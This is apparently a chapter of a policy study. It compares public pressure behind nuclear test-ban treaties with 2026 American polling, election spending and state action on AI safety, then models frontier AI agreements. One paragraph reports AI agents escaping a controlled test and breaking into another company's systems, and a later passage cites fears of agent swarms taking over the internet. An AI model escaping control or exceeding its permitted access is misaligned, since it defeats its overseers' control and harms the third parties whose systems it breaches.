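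Many weapons treaties are bans, so members can't choose how much restraint to exercise. Suppose each of the ten states either keeps a weapon or gives it up, and a state loses 5 by giving it up. Members of a coalition give it up only if one state's restraint benefits the members by at least 5 in total. A coalition with just enough members to meet this condition is stable, because if one left, the others would go back to the weapon.

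| Value of each state's restraint to every state | Members of the stable coalition | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

As fear grows, the coalition shrinks, because fewer states are enough to make the ban worthwhile for its members, and the rest can stay out and rely on them. When fear exceeds a value of 5, every state gives up the weapon even without a treaty, so the only ban that all ten join gains them nothing.

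Fear of a rival works differently, because it can prevent an agreement without changing the agreement's value, unless each side can check what the other is doing. In an earlier example, a country that adopted a policy lost 5, but its adoption gave 3 to each of the two countries, so each gained 1 if both adopted it. Suppose the policy is a halt to nuclear tests, and a country that stops alone also loses 7 because its rival pulls ahead. A ban that both sides obey is still worth 1 to each. But a country will now sign only if it puts the chance of secret cheating below one in ten, rather than the one in three that would be enough without the rivalry.

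Public concern about an issue differs from its salience, which is how much it affects votes. Most voters may tell a pollster they want a treaty, but a senator has little to fear from them if they choose their senator for other reasons.

### Fallout and the test ban

American fear of fallout grew with the hydrogen bomb. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes how the 1954 tests in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959, strontium-90, a radioactive substance that bones absorb like calcium, began to appear in wheat and milk.

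The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) turned this fear into a campaign. It announced itself in 1957 with a large advertisement in the New York Times, and a later advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known children's doctor, looking anxiously at a small girl. By late 1959, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the nuclear powers' temporary halt in testing. However, Boyer notes that opposition to testing fell whenever relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and rose when they improved. Fallout was just as dangerous in a crisis, so fear of the Soviet Union was probably displacing fear of the technology.

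From December 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them, and gave each child a button saying "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Parents eventually donated 320,000 teeth. Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, report that among bottle-fed children in St. Louis, those born in late 1954 had about three times as much strontium-90 in their incisors as those born in late 1951. The survey's results, published in 1961, showed that children were absorbing fallout, but not how many would become ill. The organisers had wanted to do a follow-up health study but never carried it out.

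Alvarez and Mangano write that the survey played a key role in the treaty. They quote Barry Commoner, a biologist who led the campaign, as saying that the Senate seemed unlikely to ratify until parents flooded it with well-informed letters about strontium-90. But Commoner was describing his own success, and Mangano directs the group that now owns the teeth. Time's *Foreign Relations*, a news report from 1963, says that only the size of the majority was ever in serious doubt. The survey also can't explain why the negotiations started in 1958, because it hadn't collected any teeth by then.

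The protests as a whole more plausibly influenced the agenda. According to Knopf, President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protest in the United States and abroad convinced his administration that any arms talks would have to begin with an end to testing. President Kennedy already favoured a ban when he took office, though his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later said that public pressure was one of his main reasons for pursuing it. Kennedy thought the fear was useful. PeaceVoice's commentary *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* quotes his July 1963 address on the treaty, in which he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones, with leukemia in their blood". Kennedy was also worried about rivals, since many more countries might acquire the bomb.

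### What the treaty left alone

Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test might look like a small earthquake. The Americans and British therefore asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three and regarded anything beyond that as spying. The negotiators eventually banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, this removed the need for inspections. After five years of failed talks, the negotiators finished the text in only twelve days.

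The exception also made the treaty acceptable to the American armed forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that the United States would run a vigorous underground testing programme and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. In late August 1963 more than 60 percent of Americans favoured the treaty and less than 20 percent opposed it. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Because the public and the Joint Chiefs both supported the treaty, these figures can't show which of them senators were following.

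Over 100 states had signed within a few months of the treaty taking effect, but most of them had no tests to give up. Of the five states that had tested a bomb or were about to, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined, and France and China refused. The standard model's coalition also has three members, but this is probably a coincidence. China and France still needed tests to build the arsenals that the other three already had, and the Chinese government called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve their monopoly. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes that tests in the atmosphere continued because these two had not signed. China carried out the last one in 1980. France held its tests in Algeria and later in Polynesia, far from most French voters.

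How deep the treaty was depends on what one wanted it to restrain. The superpowers stopped spreading the fallout that people had feared from open-air tests, and radioactivity in the atmosphere fell. But the arms race continued. The United States carried out 385 tests in the decade from 1963, up from 268 in the previous decade, although that decade included a pause of almost three years. The Soviet Union carried out fewer than before. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". National Security Archive historians conclude that it helped the superpowers develop nuclear weapons by making underground tests routine.

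The treaty also removed much of the fear that had supported it. Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 attended. Boyer attributes this decline to better relations with the Soviet Union after the Cuban missile crisis, the impression of progress that treaties gave, and the move to underground explosions, which were easy to forget. Colgan and colleagues theorize that a climate policy can weaken its opponents and so make a stricter policy easier to adopt. The partial test ban seems instead to have weakened its supporters, leaving less pressure for a complete ban.

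### The nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty

Mass protest returned around 1980 with the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop adding to their arsenals. They never did, but Knopf argues that the movement changed American policy. President Reagan had wanted to complete a large programme of new weapons before negotiating. Under pressure from the movement, his administration met the Soviets earlier than it had intended and hurried to prepare its own proposals.

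In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) statistically analysed when the United States was willing to enter talks on strategic weapons during the Cold War. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of decisions to seek arms control. His case studies covered the movement against nuclear testing, the protests of the late 1960s against missile defences, and the nuclear freeze campaign. He concluded that protest can force a government to negotiate or put a particular proposal at the top of the list, and can later help a willing president win ratification, but has little influence on the terms negotiated in between.

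One difficulty is that protest and willingness to negotiate may have a common cause. Better relations with Moscow, for instance, could encourage both, and Boyer's account of the 1950s suggests that better relations did encourage opposition to testing. That explanation does not fit the freeze movement, which grew while relations were getting worse. Knopf mentions that he was a student organiser in that movement. His results are about the decision to negotiate, and a government can enter talks to quieten its critics without meaning to reach an agreement.

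The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a harder case, because the talks did produce deep cuts, which have at least three explanations. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in western Europe unless negotiations removed the need for them. Huge protests followed. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up all such missiles, and the Soviet government refused. The first American missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in 1985. Two years later Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

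Supporters of the deployment say it worked because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. On this view, the protesters nearly prevented the treaty, because NATO would have had nothing to trade if it had given in to them. Others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and thought differently about security. Knopf argued in a 1993 article that European protest helped bring about the treaty, and Reagan's 1981 proposal was a response to western publics as well as to Moscow.

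The order of events suggests that protest, the American missile deployment and Gorbachev's leadership were each insufficient on their own. The largest protests were over by the end of 1983, so they do not explain an agreement in 1987. The American missiles were already arriving under Gorbachev's two predecessors, neither of whom accepted Reagan's proposal. Gorbachev accepted an offer that had been made before he took power. Protest may well have helped to shape that offer, although the offer's critics suspected that the Reagan administration had chosen it because Moscow was sure to refuse. If both are true, protest affected the terms of the agreement by leading the administration to propose something it did not expect to have to carry out.

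### A popular treaty that the Senate rejected

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would also end underground tests. The United States signed it on the first day, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, as Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* records. Ratification required 67 votes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, senators voted mostly along party lines.

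*Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle* (Moore 1999) reports a Gallup poll from the following week in which 59 percent thought the Senate should have ratified the treaty and 29 percent thought it should have defeated it. Even Republicans favoured ratification, by 50 percent to 39. But only 26 percent of respondents knew that the Senate had voted the treaty down.

According to a senator's speech in the Congressional Record, supporters of the treaty had encouraged a poll to persuade Republican colleagues that people cared. It found 82 percent for the treaty and 14 percent against. The poll measured concern, but the colleagues doubted salience. Asking people directly how much they care does not solve this problem. In the Gallup poll, 39 percent felt strongly that the Senate should have ratified the treaty, but only 8 percent had followed the arguments very closely. Pew Research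 Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) found that most Americans thought it very important to hear what presidential candidates would say about the treaty, though half had not noticed the vote. Democrats cared more than Republicans about hearing the candidates' views, but were less likely to have heard a lot about the Senate's decision.

Suppose that 100 voters divide as in the Gallup poll, and that the treaty would decide the vote of one in twenty supporters and one in five opponents. A senator would then lose about six votes by voting for ratification and three by voting against it. If the treaty also decided the vote of one in five supporters, voting against it would lose the senator twelve. Nobody measured these shares in 1999, but differences of this size would make it safer for a senator to side with the minority who opposed the treaty.

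Where the supporters lived and how they voted also mattered. The Democrats had 45 senators, so ratification needed votes from at least 22 Republicans. Pew Research Center found Republican voters evenly split, 37 percent to 37 percent, on whether the rejection was a good thing. Republican senators therefore had little to fear from their party's voters for opposing the treaty, and their leaders wanted them to oppose it.

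The campaign for the treaty may have hastened its defeat. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Democratic senators and activists pressed for hearings for weeks, which led the Republican leaders Trent Lott and Jesse Helms to schedule a vote suddenly. President Clinton saw that he lacked the votes and asked to withdraw the treaty temporarily, but the vote went ahead. The campaigners had set the agenda, which is where Knopf expects protest to matter, but they did not have the votes to ratify the treaty.

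The defeat denied the treaty a member but did not immediately reduce restraint in nuclear testing. The United States had not tested since 1992, and International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), from a US government information service, notes that Republican opponents still wanted to continue the moratorium. They objected to making it permanent. In Harstad and Kessler's terms, they were willing to exercise restraint themselves but refused to bind their successors.

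The treaty's rules made one refusal more damaging, because it takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them still have not, although almost 180 states have ratified in total. If each of the 44 were 95 percent likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so would be only about 10 percent. The 1963 treaty needed ratification only by its three original parties. An early Soviet draft had required France as well, but the American negotiator insisted on removing that condition.

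### Why one ban passed and the other failed

Both test bans were popular, so popularity can't account for the difference between them. In 1963 the harm from testing was visible at home, in milk and in children's teeth. In 1999 contained underground tests gave parents nothing comparable to worry about, and the remaining dangers, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly involved other countries. Visible harm at home is not always necessary for a ban. Many states that banned landmines had few victims of their own, though they also had little use for the weapon.

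Organisation is probably why the fear affected policy. SANE and the St. Louis committee gave worried parents something to do and facts to put in their letters. The later treaty had active supporters in Washington, but judging by the polls, few voters elsewhere were paying attention.

The 1963 test ban was also easier for the armed forces to accept, because they could move their tests underground. The complete ban permanently removed that option, which mattered little in a year when nobody planned to test but might matter more later. This limits what public fear can achieve, because an agreement that leaves most of the military programme in place is easier to ratify and may satisfy the public before anyone has dealt with the rest.

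For public fear to affect policy, a government must also need the frightened voters' support. Reagan faced re-election in 1984, and the freeze movement was strong enough to worry him. The senators who defeated the test ban treaty in 1999 had less reason to worry, because few voters were following it closely.

Two treaties are too few to show how much each condition contributed. Kennedy also benefited from better relations with Moscow and the support of leading Republicans, while Clinton faced a Senate that had tried and acquitted him in an impeachment trial eight months earlier. Either difference might have changed the result even if the public had felt the same both times.

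None of these conditions explains why the other side signs. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), in a paper critical of disarmament campaigns, argues that activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. If only one government faces public pressure, it may accept worse terms. Knopf's finding that protest hardly affects the details of a deal suggests that this danger was limited in the Cold War. But the Soviet government needed its own reasons to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963. It wanted to improve relations with the West and keep the bomb from China and West Germany.

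## Domestic politics of AI safety

By late 2026 most Americans wanted artificial intelligence (AI) to develop more slowly, and organisations on both sides had spent over $100 million on that year's congressional elections. Fear of AI was therefore widespread and organised, as fear of fallout had been before the 1963 test ban. It was less clear that politicians depended on voters who feared AI, many of whom cared more about prices.

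### Slowing, pausing and stopping

The number of Americans who want to slow AI depends on the choices a pollster gives them. A Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, described in the Egyptian news report *استطلاع* (Elbalad News), offered respondents four options. Thirty percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI systems until someone could assess their safety, and 47 percent wanted to slow it for the same purpose. Only 14 percent preferred the current pace, and 5 percent preferred a faster one.

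A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken online from 13 to 15 September, found more support for a pause. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 percent favoured one, 31 percent thought development should continue, and the rest did not know. Those results include no middle position, so some of the 48 percent would presumably have accepted a slowdown.

In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Almost a third weren't sure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people want to stop AI altogether, based on a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents expected AI to help with medical and scientific discoveries.

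People who agree that AI is moving too fast may have quite different worries. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the film *Terminator*.

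The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that measured fears about AI separately. In the poll, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction. Safety tests for the most powerful systems would address the fears of hacking and extinction but would do little about job losses.

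Support for rules is broader than support for slowing down. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted to make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But only 54 percent said the government should write them, and 53 percent said the companies should work out a shared set. The 97 percent therefore includes people who would be content with self-regulation.

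### Rivalry with China

President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Several pollsters have presented this argument to respondents as a choice between caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious development.

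| Poll | Choice offered | Chose caution | Chose speed or the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A careful, controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% in each party | – |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

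The margins are large, but the wording of the questions favours cautious answers. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that they oppose developing AI safely, and the pollsters did not specify in these questions what China would do while the United States took care. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made the trade-off more explicit, and a majority in its April survey still preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

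Many people who put safety first also want to compete when pollsters ask about competition separately. Quinnipiac found that 81 percent prioritized safety over staying ahead, yet 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. CBS News found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China does. A country can do both only if its lead is large enough or its rival also slows down.

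Americans rank the two goals differently, however. In the Associated Press poll, eight in ten called human control highly important, while slightly less than half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important.

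To test whether mentioning China lowers support for restraint, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question and name China in only one. Comparing separate polls is a poor substitute, but it shows no large drop. About 80 percent chose caution in a Fox poll that named China, and 77 percent chose a slowdown or a pause in a Quinnipiac poll that gave safety as the reason. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded in 2024 that the prospect of China leading in AI could soften support for restrictions, but only a minority of its respondents wanted rapid development.

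None of these questions measures support for a treaty. The 2024 poll for the AI Policy Institute came somewhat closer. Fifty percent of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build such systems as fast as possible and outpace China. But someone could want the United States to police other countries and still object to an agreement that let other countries inspect American laboratories.

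### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In the ABC poll, 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote and found that 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right wanted a pause.

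The partisan gap is narrower on questions about control than on questions about speed. Most people in both parties told the Associated Press that keeping AI under human control was important. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, describes partisan differences as negligible on mandatory safety standards and the ability to shut systems down. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in that finding, but the independent Associated Press poll gives it some support.

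Politicians have not divided neatly between left and right on AI safety. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a close Trump ally, have both called for federal action. Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Neither party has convinced the public that it can deal with AI. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters think their own side would handle it better. Sixty-seven percent disapprove of how Trump has dealt with AI. Voters in the Fox poll were also divided over who should oversee the technology, with 28 percent choosing the industry itself, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress.

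### Whether the incidents changed opinion

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Neither company noticed at first. If people needed to see an accident before they feared AI, public opinion should have shifted after OpenAI disclosed this one.

The polls show no such shift. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports that 55 percent of 1,397 adults told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier. In September, after the incident, the figure was 53 percent. Sampling error could easily account for the two-point drop, but not for the earlier eleven-point rise, which happened before any of the agents had escaped.

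Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The margin of error was three points, so the increase may be chance. The August poll also came after the July break-in, so the increase cannot measure the first reaction to it.

Worry was widespread well before that summer. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development* reports a spring 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist in which 71 percent said AI was developing too quickly. The Associated Press figure of 64 percent in October is lower, but different pollsters reach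 different people, so the gap may not reflect a fall in worry.

Other events also make the September polls hard to interpret. That month a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing down. Sixty-nine percent of those in the Reuters poll had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. Respondents who were alarmed might have been reacting to the hacking, or to hearing the people who build AI say they were frightened of it.

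### How many votes AI decides

Until the summer of 2026, AI was a good example of concern without salience. *NEW POLL* (Jain 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25 percent of all voters, did not put AI in their top two.

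In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but no other issue had risen as much over the previous year. For *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and about as many were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs. By comparison, 74 percent were worried about energy prices and 73 percent about food prices.

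AI seems to have influenced the elections of 3 November mainly through data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* gives the same 56 percent total but says the question covered AI and data centres together. Voters could call several issues crucial, and data centres were not the most important issue in CBS News' own exit poll, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

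Opposing a data centre is also different from wanting safer AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 65 percent of the 1,000 adults they sampled in August opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 percent the cost of electricity and water. Thirteen percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers.

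The researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even allowing for differences in party, ideology and demographics. But Democrats had campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have adopted the party's view rather than chosen the party because of it. Voters also had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump and reports that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been a mistake.

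Local votes are better evidence of what people thought about data centres themselves. The Free Press Journal cites a count in which voters in ten states approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, and some were only advisory. Another tracker listed 33 as passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen more to count. Developers may build elsewhere, a domestic version of the leakage that weakens national climate policies.

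### What the election money bought

Most of the campaign spending specifically over AI came from two networks of political committees. Both used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) uses election records to describe their donors.

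| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

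Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59 percent. These win rates are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI and would have won anyway.

The contested races are more informative. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. In the South Carolina Senate race, groups in or close to Leading the Future's network spent $4 million to $5 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican Darline Graham. She also lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points two years earlier.

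Both networks became more cautious as the year went on. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, an investigative news site, which found that the networks had put $50.7 million into party primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports Leading the Future's own explanation that money does more in primaries because voters don't yet know the candidates. The Intercept thought the industry had also noticed how unpopular it was.

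In most of the lobbying models discussed earlier, a lobby pays only after the government has chosen a policy, whereas election donors have to pay beforehand. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, said that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angry voters than of the industry's spending.

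Leading the Future's money can still be useful, because blocking a law takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one, and the group's candidates can block or dilute a bill without defending AI in public. People with interests in AI who were also pursuing other causes spent much more. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the election. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about half of it went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

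### Which companies gain from rules

The AI industry paid for both sides of this campaign because rules would affect its members differently. Suppose three companies spend 10, 4 and nothing on safety testing, and a new law requires each to spend 10. The first company pays nothing more, while its rivals pay 6 and 10 more. A company that already meets the requirement can therefore gain from the law, because only its rivals' costs rise.

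Anthropic presents itself as the careful company in this example, and its donations make sense on that view. They would make equal sense if its leaders cared only about safety, since voluntary testing is hard to sustain against rivals that skip it. Support for a law requiring companies to spend 15, which would cost the first company money too, would be better evidence of concern for safety. A large company might still benefit from such a law, because spending 15 is minor for a company that earns 1,000 but ruinous for a start-up that earns 20.

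Investors such as Andreessen and Horowitz hold stakes in many AI companies, including young ones, so their returns depend on how much the whole industry builds. They have also pressed for more data centres. A rule that slowed all the laboratories would matter more to them than one that shifted business from one laboratory to another.

OpenAI is not clearly on either side. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should pace itself. Brockman, its president, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. He dropped the second donation after OpenAI employees protested the campaign against Bores. Employees who are hard to replace may therefore have more influence than most voters over an AI company, or at least over how its executives spend their own money.

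A company that asks for national regulation may also be asking for less regulation overall. According to UA.News, the networks disagree above all about whether a federal law should override state laws (pre-emption). A mandatory but mild federal standard that did so would lighten the burden on any company otherwise subject to several strict state laws. Pre-emption polled worst of the proposals the AI Policy Institute tested in June. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, another group that favours regulation, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one.

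### Washington and the states

Trump has sided with the industry against the states. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes his order challenging state AI laws, which he issued even though Congress had almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on such laws. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Trump's main response to the alarm of 2026 was a voluntary accord, which he and the heads of leading technology companies signed at the White House in September. According to Elbalad News, the companies agreed to let independent bodies evaluate their models and to meet regularly to work out good practice, without any new binding federal rules. Trump said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the executives of AI companies, so under the accord the public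 must rely on people whom most of them distrust. In May, two-thirds of the 2,064 adults in a CBS News (2026) survey also doubted that federal policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

Congress passed no law in response to the July break-in before the election. The House went into recess until November, and the Straits Times reported in September that little had come of the calls for action. Democrats then won control of the House, and several promised to use it against the technology companies. Their committees can demand documents and question executives without anyone else's agreement. A law would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

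State governments have gone further. California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not passed such a law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's, have both won seats in the House with help from Public First and will bring their drafting experience with them.

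Republican governors have also responded to voters. Greg Abbott had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. It still issued some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, attacked him for a pause "in name only", promised a real one and won. Like the votes on local measures, her victory may slow the growth of computing power, but it does not require anyone to make an AI system safer.

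### Opinion in other countries

A study of 17 countries that KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, published in February 2023 found that 71 percent of people thought AI regulation was necessary. Axios, which reports the study, also cites a separate survey in which 62 percent of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. Confidence that the government could regulate AI varied much more:

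| Country | Confident in the government's ability to regulate AI |
|---|---|
| China | 86% |
| India | 70% |
| Singapore | 60% |
| United States | 49% |
| Japan | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 45% |

These figures predate the events of 2026, and the Chinese one is hard to interpret. People in China have reason to be careful about criticising their government to a stranger, so some of the 86 percent may have less confidence than they claimed. Those who answered sincerely may want strict rules, or may be content to let the government move as fast as it likes.

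Chinese citizens worried about AI would also have fewer ways to act on that worry than Americans had in 2026. China has no competitive national elections in which a group like Public First could spend money, and its leaders need not fear an embarrassing local ballot on a data centre. Officials, scientists and companies may well disagree about how fast to develop AI, but they settle such disputes inside the government and the Communist Party, largely out of public view. Official statements are a weak guide to these disputes because they give the position that won and rarely the objections to it.

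## Whether frontier AI agreements would behave differently

An agreement to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems developers can build, might need very few members. The commentator Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier. President Trump describes the United States and China as the only leading players, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

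If those two states did all the development, the standard model predicts that both would join. With b = c = 1, each would exercise 2 units of restraint instead of 1 and get a payoff of 2, compared with 1.5 if either left. A third state developing frontier AI would join as well. The model that predicts too few members for climate treaties therefore predicts full participation here.

The agreement would still be shallow, because its two members would count only the benefits to themselves. If eight other states were exposed to the same dangers, the ten together would do best with 10 units from each developing state, or 20 in total, but the agreement would deliver only 4. The count of two may also be too low, because companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands make chips and machines that frontier developers need. Counting their governments as members brings the number to four, the size at which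 states start to drop out in the standard model.

No treaty yet limits frontier AI development, so applying the objections to a future one means inferring from models and treaties about other problems. These inferences are mostly about how much a few states would promise and whether they would stay in the agreement.

### Binding later governments

Harstad and Kessler's present-biased government signs a treaty because it wants more restraint from its successors than from itself. A government could sign an AI agreement for a similar reason, since fast development brings investment and growth during its own term, while much of the danger may come later. But the bias in Harstad and Kessler's model arises from disputes over public money. Nobody has estimated β for AI, so 0.7 is only an illustration.

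The effect on membership depends on who benefits from restraint. Fraud and chatbots that harm children mostly hurt people in the country that allows them. A rule requiring companies to test products before selling them at home mainly protects the home public, so its spillover ratio s might be about 0.2. A system that escaped its developers' control could do damage anywhere. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A cap on the size of training runs, or a limit on how fast AI systems build their successors, would protect other countries about as much as the one that adopted it, so s would be close to 1. Protecting a model from theft has an s between these two, because it preserves the owner's lead and also keeps the model from criminals who could use it against anyone.

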